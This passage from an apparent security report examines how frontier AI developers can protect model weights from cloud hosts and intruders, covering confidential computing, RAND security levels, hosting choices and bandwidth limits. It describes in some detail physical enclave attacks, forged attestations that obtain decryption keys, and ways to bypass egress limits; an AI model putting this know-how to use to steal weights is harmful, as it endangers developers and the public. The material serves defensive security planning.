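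- **Software versions.** SemiAnalysis offers a free program that compares a cluster's software with the oldest versions that contain the known fixes. It sees only what a customer can see. It also includes an optional test that triggers the 2025 container escape, which is a different matter from reading a version number.
- **Processor and cache.** The machine reports which processor it has. On Amazon's cloud it also reports how the larger caches are arranged, so a customer can work out whether a neighbour shares one.
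- **Network neighbours.** InfiniBand's standard diagnostic tools list the machines that a server can see. If an unfamiliar name appears, the tenant should save the result, stop and tell the provider.
- **Network processor.** On a bare-metal server, the tenant can check whether its operating system has a management link to the separate computer on the network card. SemiAnalysis found this link open on at least one server, where it could have let a customer tamper with the barriers between tenants.
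- **Dashboards.** Every machine, project and log that the tenant can see should be its own.

A tenant can't check every protection from inside its virtual machine. Linux, for example, doesn't report or apply its VMScape protection within a virtual machine, so the tenant can't confirm that the provider has protected the underlying server. It has to ask the provider for the hypervisor's version and the date of the last update.

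Any attempt to cross a barrier between tenants needs the provider's written consent, even if the only target is another account belonging to the developer. Such attempts include escaping from containers and virtual machines, reading memory through side channels, and using a monitoring key beyond its intended purpose. They could crash a server that other customers are using if they fail, or expose those customers' data if they succeed.

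The published tests are a good model for the agreement. The provider creates two accounts for the developer, one to attack from and one to attack. To test for escapes and side channels, it places both on a machine that runs the same software as its shared machines but has no other customers. The agreement names the machines and dates, requires the testers to stop if they see anyone else's data, and sets a deadline for repairs, such as 90 days. The developer should put made-up files in the target account instead of real weights, and repeat the successful attacks after the repair, because a provider's statement that it has installed a patch doesn't prove the patch works.

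## Keeping weights unreadable to the provider

A cloud provider controls the machine a model runs on, so it can read the running model's weights even if it patches every server and separates its tenants perfectly. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the server's processor and GPUs create an enclave, a protected area of memory that the provider can't read.

The enclave still has to decrypt the weights, because GPUs compute on unencrypted numbers. Methods exist for computing directly on encrypted data, but they aren't yet practical for models of this size, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The paper, which Habryka used in the dispute over Anthropic's security commitments, sets out a reference design for running a model on a provider's machines without revealing the weights to the provider. Pattern Labs, a security company,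 is now called Irregular.

### From encrypted file to answer

Before uploading the model, the developer encrypts it with a data key. A key service holds the master key that protects the data key. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage, and a typical server loads it like this:

1. A program that the provider runs starts the enclave. The hardware calculates a hash of the enclave's code, much as measured boot does for a whole server.
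2. The encrypted weights enter the enclave through a narrow channel, its only connection to the outside.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs an attestation that contains the code's hash and the public key, and the GPU signs a statement about its own state.
4. The enclave sends this evidence to the key service.
5. The key service checks that the signatures come from genuine chips and that the hash belongs to approved code. If so, it encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Nobody without the enclave's private key can open the reply.
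6. The enclave decrypts the weights, passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection and starts answering requests. Only the model's outputs leave.

The provider handles the weights file, the network and the program that starts the enclave, but sees only encrypted weights. An intruder who forges a storage token gets a file that is useless without the key. One who controls the hypervisor can shut the enclave down but, if the hardware works, can't read what is inside it.

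This protection depends on how carefully the key service checks the evidence. If it accepts an enclave running in debug mode, an attacker can watch the enclave decrypt the weights. If it still accepts an enclave version that the developer retired because of a security flaw, an attacker can start the old version, break into it and collect the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". They also warn that a thief might keep the encrypted file for years, until somebody steals the key or breaks the encryption.

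### Where to put the key service

The easiest place to run the key service is the provider's own key-management system, which often has built-in support for enclaves, but this is the worst place if the provider is the threat. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted weights and edits one policy to allow decryption outside the enclave. The provider could also bypass the policy, because it runs the computers that enforce it.

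A developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, in its own building or with a different provider. This has the same benefits as holding any key outside the cloud, but the developer then has to secure the machine, protect a connection across the internet and write software that checks attestations correctly, which is hard. For very dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load weights. If servers restart mostly on a schedule, the key service might need to be online for only a few minutes a day.

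The key service can also run inside an enclave, so that the key never exists anywhere else. This is awkward because some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the one holding the key may have to stay on continuously.

### RAND's three conditions

RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) requires confidential computing to resist physical attack, keep the weight-encryption key inside the enclave, and run audited code that outputs only the model's responses. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for weight security but was not yet ready for production.

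The usual version of the reference design fails RAND's condition on keys because the key comes from outside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the key service to be inside an enclave. Putting it there prevents a thief at the developer's office from stealing the key, but makes the enclave's hardware the only protection. A developer that worries more about its host than about its own staff could still reasonably prefer an outside key service.

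The condition on code can be met, but it takes continuous work. The enclave's program contains no secrets, so the developer can let the provider and others inspect its source code. They also need to know that the running program matches that source code, because whoever compiles it could add a back door. The best way to check is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code separately and confirm that they get identical files.

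An attacker could also compromise the tools used to compile the enclave's software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that tools for building Intel enclaves came from the vendor's website over an unprotected connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. Any software inside the enclave, including the operating system and the machine-learning libraries, could give an attacker a way in. AI companies update their serving software often, and each update changes the hash and needs new approval.

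No widely sold server processor clearly meets the condition on physical attacks, as researchers showed in 2025.

### What current chips support

A large model needs protection on both the processor and the GPUs, and on every connection between them. Support varies by chip:

| Hardware | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Intel processors with TDX | An encrypted, attested virtual machine that the hypervisor can't read |
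| AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Much the same |
| Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Attestation, and encrypted connections to the processor and to other GPUs in the server |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | The same kind of protection across a whole rack, the largest protected group that Jain and colleagues identify |
| Google's TPUs | No support yet, according to elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* |
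| Amazon's Trainium | Amazon's promise that its staff can't log in to the server; a developer should ask whether the chip itself can attest |

Cloud providers already sell some of this protection. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer confidential computing on processors, and Google announced protected servers with Nvidia's H100 GPUs in May 2025, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

Confidential computing currently protects data only within a server or rack. Jain and colleagues point out that it doesn't encrypt traffic between racks, and that one unprotected machine in a group breaks the guarantee for the whole group. A server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs has about 1.46 terabytes of usable GPU memory, so the hypothetical two-terabyte model wouldn't fit on one. The developer would have to shrink the model, rent a protected rack, or add its own encryption between servers.

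Using several kinds of chips makes it harder to keep weights unreadable to the provider. elsiejang1 notes that Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and that OpenAI has arranged to add chips from AMD and Broadcom. If a developer protects its weights on Nvidia hardware but also runs them on a chip that doesn't support that protection, a thief can target them more easily on the second chip.

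### The cost in speed

Developers have long complained that confidential computing is slow. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies that put the delay at roughly 10–20%, but newer measurements put it much lower. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with protection on and off, using a single server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX.

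| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with improved software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Inference with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |

The delay comes from communication, since the GPU itself calculates as fast as before. Each instruction that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, producing a piece of output took about 181 separate instructions and was 2.4 times slower with protection. When the software bundled the instructions, the slowdown fell to 4%. Data passing between GPUs also needs encryption, so training, where GPUs exchange much more data, slows down more.

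Suppose a service runs on 500 pairs of eight-GPU servers, or 8,000 GPUs. To serve the same number of users, the developer would have to rent about 250 more GPUs after a 3% slowdown, or about 3,400 more after a 30% slowdown. It could easily accept 250 more for its most valuable model but would probably reject 3,400.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which would benefit from a low figure, but their paired tests are a sound method and they publish the bad results too. More importantly, they didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. They also assumed that the security works. They say weights are encrypted in GPU memory, contrary to Jain and colleagues, but their own list of what the hardware encrypts omits GPU memory.

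### Who uses it for frontier weights

No public source confirms that any frontier developer runs its best models this way. The reference design doesn't specify whether Claude runs on such a system. *Security Model*, from the AI developer Cohere, describes a commercial Cohere service that uses confidential computing, but the service's stated purpose is to hide customers' prompts and responses from the infrastructure's operator.

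Hiding prompts and hiding weights require much of the same machinery, so demand for privacy may help fund weight security. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private cloud services by mid-2027. That is one writer's forecast, and such a service could protect prompts without protecting weights. A developer that wants credit for both should state who can decrypt the prompts and who can decrypt the weights.

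### Three cheap attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the server's main memory and the processor.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Type of memory | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Read and altered data in Intel's SGX enclaves, and faked attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
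| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Took the keys that sign attestations for SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, used in newer servers | Took Intel keys that sign attestations for SGX and TDX, and other signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest servers |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs, while TDX protects whole virtual machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the price of the attack equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs cheaply from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

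The attacks exploit a compromise in the design of server chips. Intel's original SGX on personal computers could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel adopted a simpler form of encryption in which the same data in the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted result. Someone watching the memory can learn which results stand for which data and work out a secret key without breaking the encryption. The test equipment maker Keysight (2025) attributes Battering RAM and WireTap to a related weakness, the chips' failure to check whether encrypted memory is genuine and up to date.

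TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system kernel. The attack then takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives 15 minutes, and either time is short enough to carry out the attack during a maintenance visit.

None of the three attacks read weights from a GPU. GPU memory sits in the same package as the chip, where an interposer made for ordinary memory slots doesn't fit. TEE.fail threatens weights in another way, by letting an attacker use a stolen attestation key to sign a false statement that an ordinary machine is a genuine enclave. Chuang and colleagues ran unprotected programs and still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a statement from a GPU in a different computer as their own. A key service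 that accepted such evidence would send the data key to the attacker, who could then decrypt a copy of the weights.

If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker could buy a used server, extract its attestation key at home and use that key to impersonate an enclave in the cloud. The attacker would also need the encrypted file and a connection to the key service, but someone inside the provider could well have both.

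### How the chipmakers replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack works on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6, the family used in Asad and Grunseid's speed tests. Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope. According to a notice on its customer forum, Intel later updated its list of cancelled keys so that attestations from the researchers' public demonstration should fail. This helps only if Intel knows that a key was stolen, which a thief would not disclose.

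AMD gave the Battering RAM researchers a similar reply. Its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* states that AMD plans no fix, because the attack falls outside its published threat model. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article.

The vendors have a fair point that they never promised this protection, but customers can't expect a software update to add it. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors, and the researchers expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

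Besides physical attacks, Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack that defeated some of AMD's protections, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by studying encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google reported that attackers could load malicious microcode (the low-level code inside a processor) onto AMD chips. Vendors can often fix software flaws, and the key service should then refuse any machine without the fix.

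### Why the provider is the hardest attacker to stop

Guards and locked doors give most customers good protection against these attacks, because a stranger can't walk into a hyperscaler's data centre and open a server. But they can't be relied on to stop the provider, which employs the guards and controls the kernel that TEE.fail requires. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the hardware and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

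Confidential computing therefore works best against a remote attacker who has broken into the provider's software. It works less well against a technician, and worst against the provider itself, the attacker that the strictest trust choice tries to exclude. Chuang and colleagues state the consequence in their poster: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud".

The fixes that other users are adopting help only partly. Some users now check where a machine is, so that a key stolen from a server outside a data centre won't work. This stops outsiders but not the provider, whose machines are in its data centre. Chuang and colleagues also describe a stricter check, in which users accept only specific processors that they know are in secure places.

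A developer with a dedicated cluster is well placed to use the stricter check, because it can record each processor's identity when the cluster arrives and have the key service refuse all others. An attacker then has to open a server that contains a listed processor. The developer can watch for this with its own cameras and seals, if the contract allows them, and remove a processor from the list whenever someone opens its server without explanation. Removing the interposer afterwards doesn't cancel a key that the attacker has already copied.

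A better remedy would be to remove the need to trust the processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the GPU itself attests to the key service and decrypts the weights, while the rest of the server only passes encrypted data along. A probe on main memory would then reveal nothing useful. Nvidia's current design also depends on an enclave in the processor, so developers would need different chips.

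### Scrambling the layout of GPU memory

CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues, instead leaves the weights readable but makes them hard to reassemble. It loads the model's layers in random order, scatters each layer across GPU memory in two-megabyte pieces, and can reshuffle the pieces later. It also fills idle capacity on the connection between the processor and GPU with dummy traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it.

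Researchers tested CloakLM on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, they could rebuild model sections of up to 11 gigabytes from a raw copy of GPU memory in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. CloakLM's dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. CloakLM didn't slow the models' answers, but it added roughly 1.1 seconds of loading time per billion weights, which would be nearly 20 minutes for a trillion-weight model unless its GPUs loaded in parallel.

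These results are encouraging for a defence that needs no new hardware, but the test favoured the defender. The attacker tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave the right answers. A cleverer attacker might look for statistical patterns that show which pieces belong together. Jain and colleagues want rebuilding a model to cost more than training one, and an eight-hour test can't show that for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. They also simulated the attack on the processor's connection to the GPU instead of tapping a real connection.

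CloakLM's protection also depends on the server's operating system, hypervisor and firmware being uncompromised. An intruder who controls the hypervisor could read the record of where each piece went, so CloakLM gives little protection against the provider on a rented virtual machine. It is more useful inside an enclave, where the record is harder to reach and scrambling adds an obstacle for someone who reads the GPU's memory directly. It does not protect against a forged attestation, because an attacker who forges one can decrypt the stored file without needing the scrambled copy.

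### Secure modules for weights

RAND proposes a more ambitious measure for SL5, a tamper-resistant device that could run a model but not release its weights. It would resemble the hardware security modules that banks use to store encryption keys. Some of these modules erase their contents if someone opens them.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what AI security needs most. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. The paper describes the module as something to "design and build", so it is still a proposal. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers, though RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

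A tamper-resistant module for a frontier model will be much harder to build than the ones banks use to protect keys. A key is a few dozen bytes, and a small chip can use it without getting hot. The module for a frontier model would have to enclose many GPUs, carry away their heat and still detect a drill or a probe. GPUs also fail often, and a technician who can open the case to replace one could also tamper with the hardware to get at the weights. The makers might have to seal each GPU separately and replace the whole unit when it breaks. The module's manufacturer would also become an attractive target, and the module would give a developer little protection if its cloud provider were also the manufacturer.

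### Which attacker each measure stops

The table covers the case where the developer has set up each measure correctly and the chips have no unpatched software flaws. "Approved processors" means the key service accepts only machines on the developer's own list.

| Measure | Intruder in the identity system or control plane | Intruder in the hypervisor | Technician acting alone with an interposer | Team with an executive's backing |
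|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption before upload, with the key kept elsewhere | Stopped for archives; running copies may be exposed | Stopped for archives only | Stopped for archives only | Stopped for archives only |
| Confidential computing with the provider's key service | Not stopped if the intruder can change the key's policy | Stopped | Not stopped if the technician can also control the kernel | Not stopped |
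| Confidential computing with the developer's own key service | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped if the technician can get the encrypted file and forge an attestation | Not stopped |
| The same, with approved processors only | Stopped | Stopped | Has to attack a listed server without being noticed | Probably not stopped |
| CloakLM without an enclave | Not stopped | Not stopped | Slowed if copying GPU memory or tapping its connection | Not stopped |
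| Secure weight module, if someone builds one | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, if the seal works | Stopped, if the seal withstands long attack and the provider didn't make it |

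## Choosing where to host weights and limiting bulk copying

Commercial chips can't yet hide a running model from a host that has time and an executive's backing. A developer that worries about its host can still move the weights to a place where outsiders control less of the equipment, and limit the outgoing bandwidth so that copying a whole model would take years.

### Five hosting arrangements

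Prices depend on negotiation and on the supply of chips, so the last column gives only the kind of cost to expect.

| Arrangement | Provider-side paths it removes | Paths that remain | Money, speed and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud region | None | Identity system, control plane, storage, hypervisor, firmware, premises and neighbouring tenants | Nothing to build; quick to start if chips are available; few staff |
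| Government region | Many attacks that start in the provider's public cloud, and some of its foreign staff | The same layers, run by the same company | Usually dearer, with fewer chips and services; accounts need approval |
| Dedicated cluster run by a provider | Other customers on the same machines | The provider's logins, storage, firmware, management network and technicians | A long commitment; weeks or months to start; engineers to check the hardware |
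| Leased building with the developer's own machines and staff | The provider's hypervisor, control plane, identity system, storage and firmware access | The landlord's guards, power, cooling and cabling; contractors; hardware makers | Chips to buy or finance; months or years to start; hardware and security staff around the clock |
| Developer-owned data centre | The landlord as well | Builders, contractors and hardware makers | Billions of dollars for a large site; usually years to build; the most staff |

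A government region is a part of the cloud that the provider keeps separate for public agencies and the companies that handle their data. RAND gives Amazon's as an example of what SL3 requires. Such a region may have its own signing keys, which would probably have blocked attacks from the public cloud that used the Entra ID flaw. Restrictions on staff are less dependable, as Microsoft's digital escorts showed. Providers also tend to run the same software in their government and public regions, so one flaw can affect both.

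The practical drawbacks may matter more to an AI developer. Providers restrict who may open an account in a government region, and new chips and services often arrive there late. A government region would suit archived checkpoints or an unreleased model better than a product with millions of users.

A developer changes its exposure to cloud breaches most by running its own machines in a leased building. No cloud company then operates the hypervisor or the login system, so an intruder in a hyperscaler can reach the weights only if the developer creates a route. Developers may well do so for convenience. For example, if a server in the leased building fetches its checkpoints from Amazon's storage, an intruder in that storage service can copy them.

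The landlord remains a risk because it may hold keys to the doors, run the cameras and let in the people who repair the cooling. Under RAND's SL3 rules, the guards should work for the developer or a high-end security firm, not the landlord. A developer should get this requirement into the lease before signing, because it will have little bargaining power once its machines are installed.

Owning the building as well removes any risk from a landlord, but this adds little security if the lease already keeps the landlord out of the machine rooms. Who operates the machines matters much more.

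### Moves to developers' own sites

Announcements of new data centres often don't make clear who will operate the machines. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure, but its first site, in Abilene, Texas, opened on Oracle's cloud. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York, to be built with the neocloud Fluidstack. For security purposes, a site announced by OpenAI or Anthropic may be a dedicated cluster run by a cloud provider.

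Anthropic's plans for 2026 go further. *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* (US News) describes more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centres, which Anthropic would operate itself. Their combined capacity is more than one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic arranged for the investment group Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, to own and fund new American data centres while Anthropic pays rent.

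An investor that only collects rent has no need to enter the machine rooms, so it should be easier to keep out than a cloud provider. A developer worried about attacks by foreign states would still want the lease to bar government-owned investors from owning the site. Google may also keep some influence at these sites as a backer and supplier, though it would not be the host. The US News reports that Anthropic had discussed financial support from Google for the leases, and that Google co-designs some of the chips the sites could use.

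A need for more computing capacity is enough to explain these moves, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic distrusts its cloud providers. They also wouldn't protect Claude from its existing hosts while Amazon, Google and Microsoft still run copies of it. RAND warns that a thief can take a less secure copy however well other copies are protected. A developer's own site therefore helps most with weights that exist nowhere else, such as those of a model in training or one the developer has decided not to release.

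### Whether a hyperscaler's security team is better

The main argument against leaving a hyperscaler is that its security team is probably better than the developer's. RAND agrees for smaller organisations and advises them to rely on large, trusted platforms, because at SL1 and SL2 a company that builds its own security tools is more likely to create flaws than to fix them.

Microsoft put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers on its security programme for 11 months, far more than the security teams in RAND's benchmarks. For SL3, RAND's benchmark is 24 people or 5% of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger, and for SL4 it is about 100 people. A start-up with 100 employees would need nearly a quarter of them to be security specialists to meet the SL3 benchmark.

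Thiergart (2025), a leader of the task force that wrote the SL5 draft, informally estimated in the May 2025 talk *Security* that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This suggests that few of them could have matched a hyperscaler's security at the time.

The reply is that a hyperscaler has to protect hundreds of services for customers who log in from anywhere, while a developer could design a site that runs a few programs for a few people. Thiergart argues that complexity gives attackers more ways in and that SL5 requires developers to cut it radically. Storm-0558 benefited from this kind of complexity. Even a good security team at the provider also can't be relied on to stop the provider's own executives.

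The reply is convincing for a rich developer with a small, simple site, but not for most others. A small company that leaves a hyperscaler trades the rare risk of a provider breach for the more likely risk of its own mistakes, such as leaving its BMCs unpatched. Even for the best-resourced organisations, RAND recommends adding custom defences to established security tools rather than starting from scratch. A frontier developer could reasonably host its most valuable unreleased weights on its own site and keep the rest in the cloud until its team has more experience.

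### What to plan years ahead for SL5

Some protections are very hard to add once a building or chip exists. Thiergart and colleagues focus on these in the SL5 draft because they want developers to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. That is possible only if the parts that take longer to build are already in place.

| Part | What the SL5 draft requires |
|---|---|
| Chips | A built-in identity key, memory that the server can't read, encrypted links between chips, and protection against tampering |
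| Building | An unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, with intrusion alarms and double-door entrances that stop anyone from following a colleague in |
| Stray signals | A shielded building, filtered power, and racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power |
| Network | No connection to the outside world, and a separate "weight enclave" within a single building for every system that touches the weights |
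| Staff | Five levels of vetting, with only the top level allowed in unescorted and at least two such people present at all times |

The chip features need the earliest start, because a buyer has to ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip, and Thiergart and colleagues expect them to take years to develop. The building rules come from ICD 705, the American standard for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. These rules also ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

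An ordinary cloud region can't meet these requirements, because customers connect to it from outside. A provider could in principle run a building that meets them, but its technicians would need the top level of vetting or a constant escort. A leased building might also qualify. The draft leaves open how separate a secure area's power, cooling and fire suppression must be, which would matter a great deal in a building with other tenants.

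SL5 would also slow a developer down and cause it to lose staff. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that American security clearances take too long for AI companies, that many of their engineers aren't US citizens, and that few would move to a remote data centre. The draft partly addresses this by allowing secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to the data centre through two encryption devices from different suppliers. It replaces government clearances with private vetting, but leaves open whether that vetting is good enough and whether a building's certification means much when the company's own security chief signs it.

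Customers may not be able to use a model secured at SL5. Thiergart raised this as an open question in 2025, and the draft's main example is a developer that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. A developer might then sell access to a less capable model hosted on an ordinary cloud and reserve its best model for internal use.

Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He proposes that the US government start with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. Full-scale, government-owned sites costing tens of billions of dollars would follow. Nevo thinks a data centre this secure is unlikely to be built without government support, partly because a company that alone spends heavily on security may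 fall behind its competitors.

Official guidance on these buildings is still in preparation. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review, treats data centres that train frontier models as a distinct class because they concentrate so much value. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers the computers but leaves the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. A developer signing a long lease now should leave room in the contract for future requirements.

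### How long a copy takes

Frontier weights are so large that they are impractical to steal over a slow enough connection. For SL3, RAND suggests that a developer could let its researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, provided the server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour.

RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief will keep only four bits of each weight, since models still work fairly well at that precision. A model with a trillion weights then shrinks from two terabytes to 500 gigabytes:

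1,000,000,000,000 weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500 gigabytes

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour | About 143 years |
| 1 megabyte a second | Just under 6 days |
| 10 gigabits a second | Under 7 minutes |

Compressing the weights further would shorten all of these times. A thief may also not need the whole model. RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities in some designs, and copying that much at 400 kilobytes an hour would take about 36 years. It therefore recommends a large safety margin, setting limits as if the model were at most a tenth of its size in memory.

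The limit also has to apply to all users combined. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each receive a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with no more than 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than 40 years to take 500 gigabytes, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months. RAND's SL5 rules allow up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network, so the same theft would also take ten months. Much of the protection at SL5 therefore comes from requiring several people to review and approve anything that leaves.

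At SL4, RAND extends the limit to every continuous connection out of the protected setup and wants hardware, such as low-capacity cables, to enforce it. The total data sent out each year should stay below a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%, though RAND says the right threshold needs more research. For a 500-gigabyte model, 5% is 25 gigabytes a year.

A busy public service couldn't stay within that limit. If a pair of servers produces 1,500 words a second, at about six bytes a word, it sends out roughly 280 gigabytes a year, more than ten times the limit. A service with 500 such pairs sends out 500 gigabytes of answers every 31 hours. A thief who could disguise weights as answers could in principle take the model in that time, although customers would notice if the real answers stopped.

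This probably explains much of the disagreement among RAND's experts. Some called output limits incredibly useful and said they needn't get in the way of legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The first group is right about research and training, where little data needs to leave the building, but the second has a good case about popular products, which also need other controls, such as hardware that accepts only questions and returns only answers.

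Thiergart and colleagues accept that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest ways to save capacity, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or summarising results before sending them out. They haven't chosen a threshold.

Even a much looser limit is useful if somebody is monitoring transfers. At one megabyte a second, stealing the weights takes most of a week instead of minutes, which gives the developer time to notice and cut the connection.

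### Where the limit has to sit

Anthropic's controls already include limits on outgoing bandwidth. A cloud tenant normally sets such a limit in its serving software, on a gateway machine or in the provider's network settings. This works well against a dishonest employee or a thief with an employee's password, because their traffic has to pass through the point where the limit is set.

An attacker who controls the provider's systems can bypass a tenant's limit on outgoing traffic. Suppose a tenant limits its gateway to 400 kilobytes an hour but keeps a readable copy of the 500-gigabyte model in the provider's storage. An intruder in the storage service can copy the file from the provider's disks and send it over the provider's own network at 10 gigabits a second. The theft takes less than seven minutes, and none of the traffic passes through the tenant's gateway. An intruder in the hypervisor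 could read the weights as they pass through the server's main memory, and an intruder in the control plane could raise a limit that the tenant had set there.

| Where the limit sits | Thief with an employee's password | Intruder in the provider's storage or hypervisor | Attacker who controls the provider's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's software or gateway | Limited, unless the password can change the setting | Not limited | Not limited |
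| Provider's switches at the edge of a dedicated cluster | Limited | Limited only if the storage is inside the cluster and every route out passes through those switches | Not limited |
| Developer's hardware at the edge of a locked room or building | Limited | Limited if every readable copy is inside | Limited if every cable out passes through the hardware |

A limit therefore has to sit at a physical boundary around the weights, on equipment that the provider can't reconfigure or bypass. For it to work against the provider, the developer has to make sure of the following:

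1. **Copies.** Every readable copy is inside the boundary, including backups and failed disks. Files that the developer encrypted before upload can stay outside if the key does too.
2. **Cables.** Every connection out passes through the limit. That includes the management network that serves the BMCs.
3. **Control.** Only the developer can replace or adjust the limiting hardware, and doing so takes two people.
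4. **Doors.** Guards check equipment and people on the way out, since one small drive can hold the whole model.

A developer can't arrange this in an ordinary or government region, where the provider owns the network and the disks. It might manage it on a dedicated cluster if the provider agreed to a separate room with its own storage, let the developer install the limiting hardware and gave up any other connection to the room, which would make the arrangement close to a leased building. In a building that the developer leases and runs itself, the boundary can simply be the outer wall of the machine room.

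Thiergart and colleagues require developers to use encrypted drives for legitimate copies too large for the limit. That is easy enough for a finished model, which is rarely transferred. It is much harder when several sites train one model together, because they normally exchange large amounts of data constantly. The draft suggests that sites might swap drives once a day for some kinds of training, but says the rule could make training across several sites impossible.

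The developer should also test the limit. At SL4, RAND recommends running software inside the protected setup that continually tries to copy itself to an internet address. On a cluster that a provider helps run, the test should also try to copy dummy files out from the BMCs and the storage system, because a tenant's own monitoring would miss those routes.

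## Estimating shared exposure when developers use the same provider

Secure buildings and bandwidth limits protect individual sites, but the leading developers run their models at many sites, most of which they rent from the same few companies. Their exposure therefore also depends on how many providers hold each developer's weights and how many developers store weights with each provider.

### Who hosts whose models

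Developers don't publish the locations of their weights, so the evidence has to come from contracts, stock-market filings and lists of subprocessors, the companies that handle a developer's customer data. A cloud provider on such a list probably runs the developer's models for customers, though it might only store chat records. A provider that the developer uses only for training doesn't have to appear on the list.

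The broadest source is *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a September estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of how much computing capacity each leading developer uses. It found that cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) rely mainly on chips that they or their parent companies own.

| Developer | Hosts | What is public about training and inference |
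|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon, Cerebras | All six handle customer data, which suggests inference; no public list of training sites |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave, SpaceX | One Amazon campus does both; Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve customers |
| Google | Its own data centres, plus GPUs from SpaceX under a deal due to start in October 2026 | Both at its own sites; the purpose of the SpaceX GPUs isn't public |
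| Meta | Its own data centres, plus deals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius | Its known large training clusters are its own |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's two Colossus sites near Memphis, and probably Oracle | Trained Grok 2 at Oracle in 2024 |
| Mistral | Its own machines in France, Google, and customers' machines | Customers run much of the inference themselves |
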